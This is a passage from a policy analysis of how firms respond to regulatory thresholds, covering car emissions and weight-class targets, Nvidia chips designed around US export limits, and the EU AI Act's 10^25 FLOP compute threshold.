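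An invented example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a carmaker can meet the rule honestly with technology that costs €1,000 per car and saves the buyer €600 in fuel. If the carmaker passes on the full cost, the buyer ends up €400 worse off than before the rule. Now suppose the carmaker can get the same official figure by spending €100 on preparing the test car. The buyer pays €100 more and saves no fuel, so she is €100 worse off than before the rule but €300 better off than she would be under honest compliance.

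She may also have been fooled into expecting the €600 of fuel savings. Such exaggeration misleads only buyers who were already close to indifferent between two cars, and they lose little by choosing wrongly. A buyer who would otherwise prefer a rival car by €200 now picks the wrong one and loses €200, while a buyer who prefers the rival by €700 still buys it and loses nothing. If every manufacturer exaggerates by the same amount, hardly anyone changes their choice of car.

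Reynaert and Sallee documented a steep rise in gaming and then ran simulations fitted to the European car market. They report that, over a wide range of assumptions, the benefit from lower prices was about ten times the harm from mistaken choices. They also calculated that an emissions rule roughly triples what a single company gains by gaming while all its competitors stay honest. An exaggerated figure attracts customers even without the rule, but under the rule it also lets the company avoid compliance costs and undercut its honest rivals.

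The argument depends on the technology costing more than buyers would save. That is plausible for a strict rule, because carmakers would already have had good reason to fit any technology that cost less than it saved. But if buyers tend to undervalue future fuel savings, they may have turned down technology that would have paid for itself, and gaming then deprives them of it. The argument also considers only buyers. A carbon rule exists mainly to protect other people, who lose the whole reduction in emissions that honest compliance would have brought. Since the manufacturer and the customer can both gain from gaming, a regulator cannot count on customers to complain about it.

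### Heavier cars in Japan

In Japan, carmakers made cars heavier to qualify for easier fuel-economy targets. The government set the targets by weight class, with lower targets for heavier cars. Under the targets for 2015, a car weighing 1,195 kilograms had to travel 18.7 kilometres on a litre of fuel, while a car one kilogram heavier had to travel only 17.2. If a car just below the boundary missed its target, the manufacturer could improve the engine or add a little weight.

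Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for the second response using the bunching method that economists apply to tax records. They found an excess of cars just above each weight boundary, because heavier cars had an easier target. When the government redrew the weight classes, the excess moved to the new boundaries, which carmakers' ordinary preferences about weight could hardly explain.

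Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule made about 10 per cent of the cars on the Japanese market heavier, by an average of about 110 kilograms. Extra weight raises fuel consumption, which the policy was supposed to reduce, and makes a car more dangerous to people outside it. Ito and Sallee put the welfare cost at around $1 billion a year, mainly because of additional deaths. This figure depends on how strongly weight affects the risk of death and on the value placed on a life, so it is less certain than the bunching.

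All the measurements, including the declared weights, were accurate, and the cars met the target for their class. The manufacturers must have acted deliberately, since a car's weight is a design decision and random variation would not cluster at the class boundaries. The cars that gained weight did more harm, although the targets may still have improved fuel economy across the market. This was the only one of the three episodes without a misleading test result, so a better test would not have helped.

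A single fuel-economy target for all cars would be easy for a small hatchback to meet and very expensive for a family van. Ito and Sallee explain that easier targets for heavier vehicles can be fairer and more efficient, because they bring manufacturers' costs of saving another litre of fuel closer together. But a government can get the same result without rewarding weight if it sets one target and lets companies trade credits. The maker of vans can then pay the maker of hatchbacks to save the fuel more cheaply.

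A smooth formula would remove the steps, but manufacturers would still have an incentive to make heavier cars. In 2024 the EU's CO2 targets also rose with the average mass of a manufacturer's cars, according to the European Environment Agency. They rose in a straight line, so no particular weight was especially attractive, but every extra kilogram loosened the target slightly. Economists would find no bunching under such a rule even if all manufacturers made their cars heavier.

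### Repairs to the European tests

From 2017, Europe replaced its old laboratory test with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and leaves carmakers less freedom over tyres, batteries and temperature. Díaz and colleagues compared the road emissions of cars registered in 2018 with official figures from both tests. The gap was 30 per cent under the old test and about 8 per cent under the new one. *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), which used data from cars' own fuel meters, found a larger gap of 21 per cent for petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021. It also found that the new test had roughly halved the gap between road and official emissions.

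CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that the ICCT's Peter Mock expected this improvement but warned that new loopholes could let the gap widen again. In the German drivers' records, the gap rose slowly from 8 per cent in 2018 to 12 per cent in 2023 and then levelled off.

The changeover also gave companies an incentive to score badly on the new test. The EU defined its 2025 targets as a percentage cut from each company's 2021 results on that test, so a company with higher results in 2021 would have an easier target later. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that raising the starting results by 10 grams per kilometre would wipe out more than half of the rule's fuel savings up to 2025. When a company's future target depends on its baseline, the company has reason to postpone improvements until the baseline is recorded.

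In 2017 the EU added a nitrogen oxide test on public roads, using portable instruments like the ones that had exposed Volkswagen. The route, traffic and weather differ from one drive to the next, so software has no fixed driving pattern to recognise. The first version allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and the EU has since tightened the allowance. Roadside measurements of passing cars' exhaust have found far lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under this test than from those sold shortly before it. Here the change seems to have worked, because the regulator now measures something close to the actual harm.

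Independent testers can also look for hidden software by varying the test conditions. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method and applies it to two Mercedes-Benz cars. A car might pass the standard test but emit several times as much when the tester starts with a warm engine or drives the same schedule slightly faster. If the change in conditions cannot physically explain the increase, software is probably the cause. This method needs no access to the code, but it can only catch a device that responds to a condition the tester thought to change.

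To track CO2 emissions, the EU collects data from cars on the road. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a meter that records all the fuel they use and the distance they travel. The latest data from the European Environment Agency cover 9.9 million cars and vans. A manufacturer can no longer avoid scrutiny by preparing one car for one test, because the meter records ordinary driving over the vehicle's life.

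So far the gap that these meters measure has not closed. Díaz and colleagues analysed data from nearly 8 million cars and found that the gap for combustion cars and ordinary hybrids rose from 18 per cent for those registered in 2021 to 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. It ranged from 9 per cent for Toyota to 26 per cent for Renault and Fiat. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions for all new cars fell by 28 per cent, while average emissions on the road fell by an estimated 15 per cent. Nearly all of the real reduction came from electric cars. Among cars with an engine, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and real emissions by 1 per cent.

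Plug-in hybrids have by far the largest gap, and it comes from a formula. These cars can run on a battery or on an engine, so the regulator has to assume how much driving owners will do on each. The official figure is

official CO2 = U × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − U) × (CO2 in engine mode)

The utility factor, U, is the assumed share of driving in battery mode. LeRaffl gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 grams per kilometre on its engine. Its official figure is 40 grams if U is 75 per cent and 120 grams if U is 25 per cent.

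The EU's assumption was far too generous, because many owners seldom plug their cars in. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more than their official figure, rising to 401 per cent more for those registered in 2023. In September 2026 the campaign group T&E published newer figures in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*. Cars registered in 2024 averaged 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 24 in the official data. Conventional cars averaged 169 on the road, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14 per cent less. newmobility.news' *ICCT* (2026) reports an estimate of 20 million tonnes of uncounted CO2 a year. The calculation assumes that each car travels 240,000 kilometres, so the figure is the extra CO2 that one year's new plug-in hybrids will emit over their lifetimes.

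The EU had planned to lower the utility factor in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. On 28 November 2026, the day before the second step was due to start for new models, the Commission proposed postponing it to 2030 for plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres. Potter reports in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* that the Commission wants to update the factor regularly from 2030 using real driving data. According to LeRaffl, a committee of national officials will vote on the proposal on 8 December. If it passes, carmakers will have another threshold to design for, because a plug-in hybrid with a range of 79 kilometres will get a worse official figure than one with 80.

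## Chips designed to meet export limits

Since 2022 the United States has published numerical limits on the chips that companies may sell to China without a licence. After each new set of limits, Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, has designed chips for Chinese customers that fall just below them. This response can be observed more directly than the one Ito and Sallee studied, because they had to infer from statistics that Japanese carmakers were adding weight to reach an easier target.

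### The 2022 limits

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), it set one limit on a chip's processing performance and another on the speed of its interconnect, the link through which chips exchange data. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both limits, and BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

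BIS scored a chip's arithmetic by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. A chip can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the score is about the same whichever length the manufacturer quotes.

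The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the A100's speed. Developers train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips that must keep sharing their results, so a slow link leaves the chips idle. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, which also exempted the fast graphics cards that gamers use one at a time.

Nvidia could comply with the rule by lowering only its chips' interconnect speed. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it announced the A800, which matches the A100's arithmetic speed but has an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, a version of the newer H100 with the interconnect cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800's arithmetic score of 15,832 was still more than three times the arithmetic limit. Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation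 but hardly at all for AI. A company spokesperson said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit.

### What DeepSeek did with the H800

DeepSeek provides the best evidence of how much capability the 2022 limits left available. It trained DeepSeek-V3, the model that outscored Meta's with less than a tenth of the compute, on 2,048 H800s. Based on the chip-hours it reported, the main run took about 54 days.

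DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the slow interconnect. According to the company's technical report, they reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. They also limited how many machines the model could send each token to. These workarounds took engineering effort and some of each chip's capacity, but the restriction did not prevent the run.

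DeepSeek's success was partly due to its efficient methods, which would have reduced the number of chips it needed of any type. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the controls held it back. But the H800 could do arithmetic essentially as fast as an H100, and training consists mostly of arithmetic.

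BIS restricted exports of the H800 in October 2023. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s. A regulator can change an export limit quickly, but it cannot recall chips that companies have already shipped, which keep working for years.

### The 2023 revision

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the interconnect limit to cover chips that fell below the old limits but "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. An arithmetic score of 4,800 or more, now called total processing performance (TPP), was enough on its own to bring a chip under control. Both the A800 and the H800 met this threshold.

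BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie says it was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer divides a chip of 800 square millimetres and a TPP of 16,000 into eight equal chips, each has a TPP of only 2,000 but still has a performance density of 20.

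Export controls covered data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. For some of these chips, sellers could give BIS advance notice instead of applying for a licence.

BIS exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card that small AI teams also use, exceeded this limit, with a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090D for China, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,708. A data-centre chip with the same density, about 7.7, would have been controlled.

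Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled. BIS counts the disabled area when it calculates density, which helped the chip qualify. A smaller chip with the same speed could have exceeded the density limit. Like the Japanese weight classes, the rule gave manufacturers a reason to include material that did nothing useful.

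The table compares each chip with the limits it faced, using Nvidia's specifications and rounding the densities.

| Chip | Limits of | Arithmetic score (limit) | Other measure (limit) | Controlled for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022 | 4,992 (4,800) | Interconnect 600 GB/s (600) | Yes |
| A800 | 2022 | 4,992 (4,800) | Interconnect 400 GB/s (600) | No |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 (4,800) | Interconnect 900 GB/s (600) | Yes |
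| H800 | 2022 | 15,832 (4,800) | Interconnect 400 GB/s (600) | No |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,832 (4,800) | Density 19.4 (5.92) | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | 2023 | 5,285 (4,800) | None for gaming cards | Yes |
| RTX 4090D | 2023 | 4,708 (4,800) | None for gaming cards | No |
| H20 | 2023 | 2,368 (2,400) | Density 2.9 (3.2) | No |

### Why the H20 stayed useful

The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, more than the H100's 3,350. BIS also no longer limited interconnect speed, so Nvidia could restore the full 900 gigabytes per second.

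Memory bandwidth matters because a language model must read all its active parameters from memory each time it produces a token. If a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, is answering a single user, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes per token. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, and the H20 can perform 296 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, enough for more than 2,000 tokens. Nearly all its arithmetic capacity goes unused, so disabling much of the H100's arithmetic capacity does not slow responses for this user.

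Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. In this example, arithmetic speed starts to limit the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Long conversations make memory bandwidth more important again, because the chip must also read a stored record of each user's text.

Training depends much more on arithmetic, where the H20 was far weaker. Running at the same share of their peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s, 2,048 H20s would need about a year to complete DeepSeek's 54-day training run. The 2023 revision therefore made it harder to train large models on chips that Nvidia could freely sell in China, but did much less to limit how many people there could use a model.

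Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked memory that companies build into AI chips. These controls applied only to memory shipped separately, so a Chinese customer could still buy 96 gigabytes of it inside each H20.

### Warnings about redesigned chips

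In December 2023, before the H20 went on sale, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chip companies at a defence conference that if they redesigned a chip "around a particular cut line" and it let China do AI, she would put it under export controls "the very next day". Nine days later she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, since most would have commercial uses. She added that it could not sell the most powerful chips, which would let China train frontier models.

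Neither statement settled how the government would treat a chip that was poor at training models but good at running them. Raimondo left office in January 2025 without restricting the H20. In April 2025, sixteen months after her warning, the government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect speed or combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell.

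Nvidia then designed another chip to fit the new memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company was preparing the RTX 6000D, a card with a bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second.

### Licences in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration relented and promised Nvidia licences to sell the H20 in China. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Chinese regulators wanted companies to buy domestic chips and discouraged them from ordering Nvidia's.

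In December 2025 President Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to JD Supra. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the change on the ground that export controls should evolve with technology.

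BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The new limits are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip below both still needs a licence if the older limits cover it, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of refusing by default.

This time BIS fitted the limits to existing products. AMD's specifications put the MI325X at a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just inside both limits. The conditions also give manufacturers little reason to design another chip only for China. The policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers, so a chip with no American customers has a quota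 of zero. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment.

These conditions do not apply to chips that fall below the older limits and need no licence. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (November 2026) described compliant cards as one of the two ways Chinese companies get Nvidia computing power, although both were running short. Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* reported that Nvidia planned to ship another chip designed for Chinese customers by the end of 2026. Nvidia called the report incorrect and said it had no China-specific version of the product on its roadmap, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026).

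*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published in Ya Libnan, puts Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November the company announced that it had stopped these shipments. It gave no reason, so Chinese policy or politics in Washington may have contributed to the halt as much as the licensing conditions did.

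### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use unmodified chips by renting them in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that since 2009 BIS had not treated the supply of computing power over a network as an export. A company in Shanghai could therefore use a chip in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. (Smuggling is evasion and needs no redesign, but Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that some chips from $12 billion of Nvidia deals with the company Megaspeed may have reached China.)

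A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Morrison Foerster lists no change to the January policy on the H200.

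The new threshold applies to the combined TPP of many chips. A data centre can supply up to 757 H200s and remain below it. DeepSeek's cluster of H800s would have totalled about 32 million TPP. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot get below the threshold simply by dividing one cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether BIS would count their sites together, and to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers.

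However, TPP measures a chip's speed, while the size of a training run is measured by its total number of operations. A customer with 757 chips as fast as DeepSeek's could complete a run as large as DeepSeek's in about five months.

### Compliance or circumvention?

Nvidia argues that it met the specification BIS published. Huang wrote in his December 2026 Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully." A published limit would no longer give companies legal certainty if officials punished them for staying below it. Raimondo's remarks to Reuters also show that the government wanted some sales to continue.

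However, BIS had published the purpose of its export limits along with the numbers, and the A800 and H800 did little to serve that purpose. A customer free to buy an H100 would have had no reason to want the same chip with a slower interconnect. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Her criticism was not limited to redesigned chips, but her question about the government applies to them too, because BIS chose the two-part test that made the H800 legal.

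Nvidia clearly designed these chips to stay below the export limits and reported their specifications accurately, so the dispute is about how much capability it removed. The H800 comes close to pure regulatory arbitrage, because Nvidia reduced a feature that the rules measured but kept nearly all of the chip's value for training. The reduction in the RTX 4090D was real but small, at about a tenth of the RTX 4090's arithmetic performance.

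The H20 is harder to judge. It has 85 per cent less arithmetic performance than the H100, which makes it much less useful for training, but it has more memory bandwidth, which BIS did not limit. Allowing the H20 was reasonable if the government's aim was to slow the training of Chinese frontier models, as Raimondo's remarks suggest. If the government also wanted to limit how widely China could use the models it already had, the 2023 rule should have limited memory bandwidth from the start.

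## The EU AI Act's training-compute threshold

In the EU's AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply by default above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Unlike the US chip limits, this threshold is only a presumption. A developer can argue that a model above it is harmless, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model below it.

### From general-purpose model to systemic risk

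Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many other products. That gives a small developer little to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than that is probably general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that much. The threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it has unusually broad abilities.

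The Act puts a general-purpose model in a higher class, "with systemic risk", if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission does not regard the level required as fixed, so a model that qualifies today may not qualify in two years.

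Article 52 gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run starts, and to notify it at that point if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer worked it out.

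A developer can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores well below those of the leading models. Pointing to safeguards does not help, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the training compute and the number of registered users. In its 2025 analysis *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, the law firm Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek's,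 whatever its compute.

### What a developer takes on above the threshold

All providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to Pinsent Masons, the developer of a model above the threshold must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

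These duties form a notch, but the cost of crossing it differs greatly between companies. A company that already has a model above 10^25 FLOP can reuse some of its safety measures for the next one, so it saves little by keeping that model below the threshold. The added cost is larger for a company crossing the threshold for the first time, particularly if it releases open-source models. Above the threshold, open-source developers lose their exemptions from most of the documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. Developers below the threshold may sign up to the safety commitments voluntarily, much as many British firms register for VAT before they have to.

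### Which compute counts

The European Commission says a developer should count all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That includes the main training run, later fine-tuning, and generating private synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Every operation counts equally regardless of numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

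The guidelines exclude compute used for evaluations and safety tests. Counting it would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less. The guidelines also exclude failed experiments, research that only teaches the staff something, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that grade a model's answers while it learns. When a developer distils a smaller model from a larger "parent" model, the compute used to train the parent does not count towards the smaller model's total.

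Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a new model's total if the developer keeps the data private, but apparently not if it publishes the data. The Commission excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Suppose that a model with 400 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for everything else would be above the 10^25 FLOP threshold if it kept the text private and below it if it published the text.

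### A model that grows past the threshold

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, this takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The company does not have to notify anyone, but the Commission expects it to keep monitoring the total. Six months after release, the company decides to train the model on another 2 trillion tokens, which adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the extra training will carry the model over the threshold, even if that training has not finished.

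Calling the result a new model would not help, because the Commission treats everything a company does to a model after its main training run starts, before or after release, as work on the same model. The company could dispute this, because a recital in the Act describes the relevant compute as compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment". The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

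The outcome would be different if an unrelated customer did the same extra training. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it changes the model significantly, for which the Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original. The customer's 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP is 13 per cent of 9 × 10^24, so the customer would not become a provider, and the original developer does not have to count training that others do independently. Nobody would owe the extra duties unless the Commission intervened, even though training the modified model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The original developer cannot avoid the duties by hiring a contractor to do the extra training, because work done on its behalf counts as its own.

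The one-third rule allows more compute for modifying larger models. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could use almost 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it. A company that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 32 per cent of the original compute, would stay below the limit, but a start-up that used the same amount to train a model from scratch would exceed the 10^25 threshold and have to notify the Commission.

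The Commission chose a ratio because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This is a fair reason not to use a fixed number, but it lets companies do the most unregulated training on the most powerful models. If a company modifying a model with systemic risk neither knows nor can estimate the original's training compute, it gets a much lower limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The guidelines do not specify whether to add up several rounds of modification that each use less than a third of the original's compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may be large enough for the rule to apply yet.

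### Has anyone stopped just below 10^25 FLOP?

A developer gives up little performance by staying below the threshold if its planned model would only just exceed it. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, stopping at 10^25 FLOP would raise a model's loss by less than 1 per cent if the developer had planned to use 1.2 × 10^25, but by about 12 per cent if it had planned to use 10^26, a serious handicap against its competitors. Any bunching the threshold causes should therefore come from developers whose models would otherwise have been slightly above it.

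The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models and estimates their training compute. Kumar and Manning (2025) used it for a forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* but did not test for bunching. Such a test would be hard because there are so few models. Up to 2023, the database had 19 models above 10^24 FLOP, of which four were above 10^25. If the other 15 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only one or two would fall between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and four or more would fall there by chance about 5 per cent of the time. More models have appeared since, but still far fewer than the 968,353 companies in the British VAT study.

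The compute figures are also rough. Many leading developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it from clues such as the hardware they used. Suppose that ten developers deliberately stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and that each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The ten models would appear in the database scattered between about 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with nearly half of them above the threshold, and the spike would disappear.

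Official figures would be better, but they have gaps too. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 9.5 × 10^24 and be within the Commission's 30 per cent error margin. Under the guidelines, the developer should use its best judgement, but an outsider would struggle to prove that it had chosen a convenient estimate. Developers below the threshold also do not have to notify the Commission, so it would have to ask them for their figures, whereas a tax office receives returns from people on both sides of a tax threshold.

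DeepSeek probably did not limit DeepSeek-V3's training compute to avoid regulation. The model used about a third of the 10^25 threshold, so DeepSeek could have used about three times as much compute and still stayed below it. Most of the best-known developers have crossed the threshold. Epoch counted about 30 models above it by April 2025, including six from the previous two months. A few smaller companies may have limited their training compute because of the threshold without this showing in public data.

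### How many models the threshold catches

To forecast the number of models above a threshold, Kumar and Manning first project the world's total AI compute, which they expect to grow about fourfold each year. For 2025 and 2026, they assign 40 per cent of it to training models that are released, and for later years 30 per cent. They then divide this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90 per cent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

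| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning's method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP for the end of 2024, close to Epoch's count of 24. By April 2025, the count was about 30, already almost at the bottom of the forecast range for the end of that year. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. This fits the forecast but is too vague to test it closely.

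The number of models subject to the Act's duties could be higher or lower than Kumar and Manning forecast. Their forecast includes models that companies never offer in Europe and leaves out modified versions that might count separately. They also mention that the law could discourage companies from releasing models above the threshold, which would make the forecast too high.

A threshold could also move with the training compute of the largest model so far. In one forecast, a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change between 2025 and 2028. This would give regulators a steady workload. Developers would find it harder to plan models that fall just below the threshold, but also harder to know years ahead which rules would apply to them.

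### Pressure to change the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, which it can do without reopening the whole Act. In 2025 a Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models probably exceeded the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to supervise but exclude more of the capable models trained with less compute, and lowering it would have the opposite effects.

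Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that increase would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the Act. According to Euronews (2025), the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the Commission had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold".

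The Commission has moved slowly. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave less priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. The Commission would need those criteria to deal with capable models that use little compute. By April, according to Bertuzzi, it had not committed to changing the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online text of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

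### The research exemption

A developer can also avoid the duties by not releasing its model. Article 2 exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) reads this second exemption as protection for companies' internal research. It warns that researchers who publish their models, as is customary in the field, could lose the exemption early.

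Companies also use unreleased models for their own work. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and a company could keep a model to itself permanently, for example to help design the next one. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes whether the Act covers such use as an open question. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that answers a company's customer complaints would probably count as on the market, but one that only runs experiments for its researchers might not.

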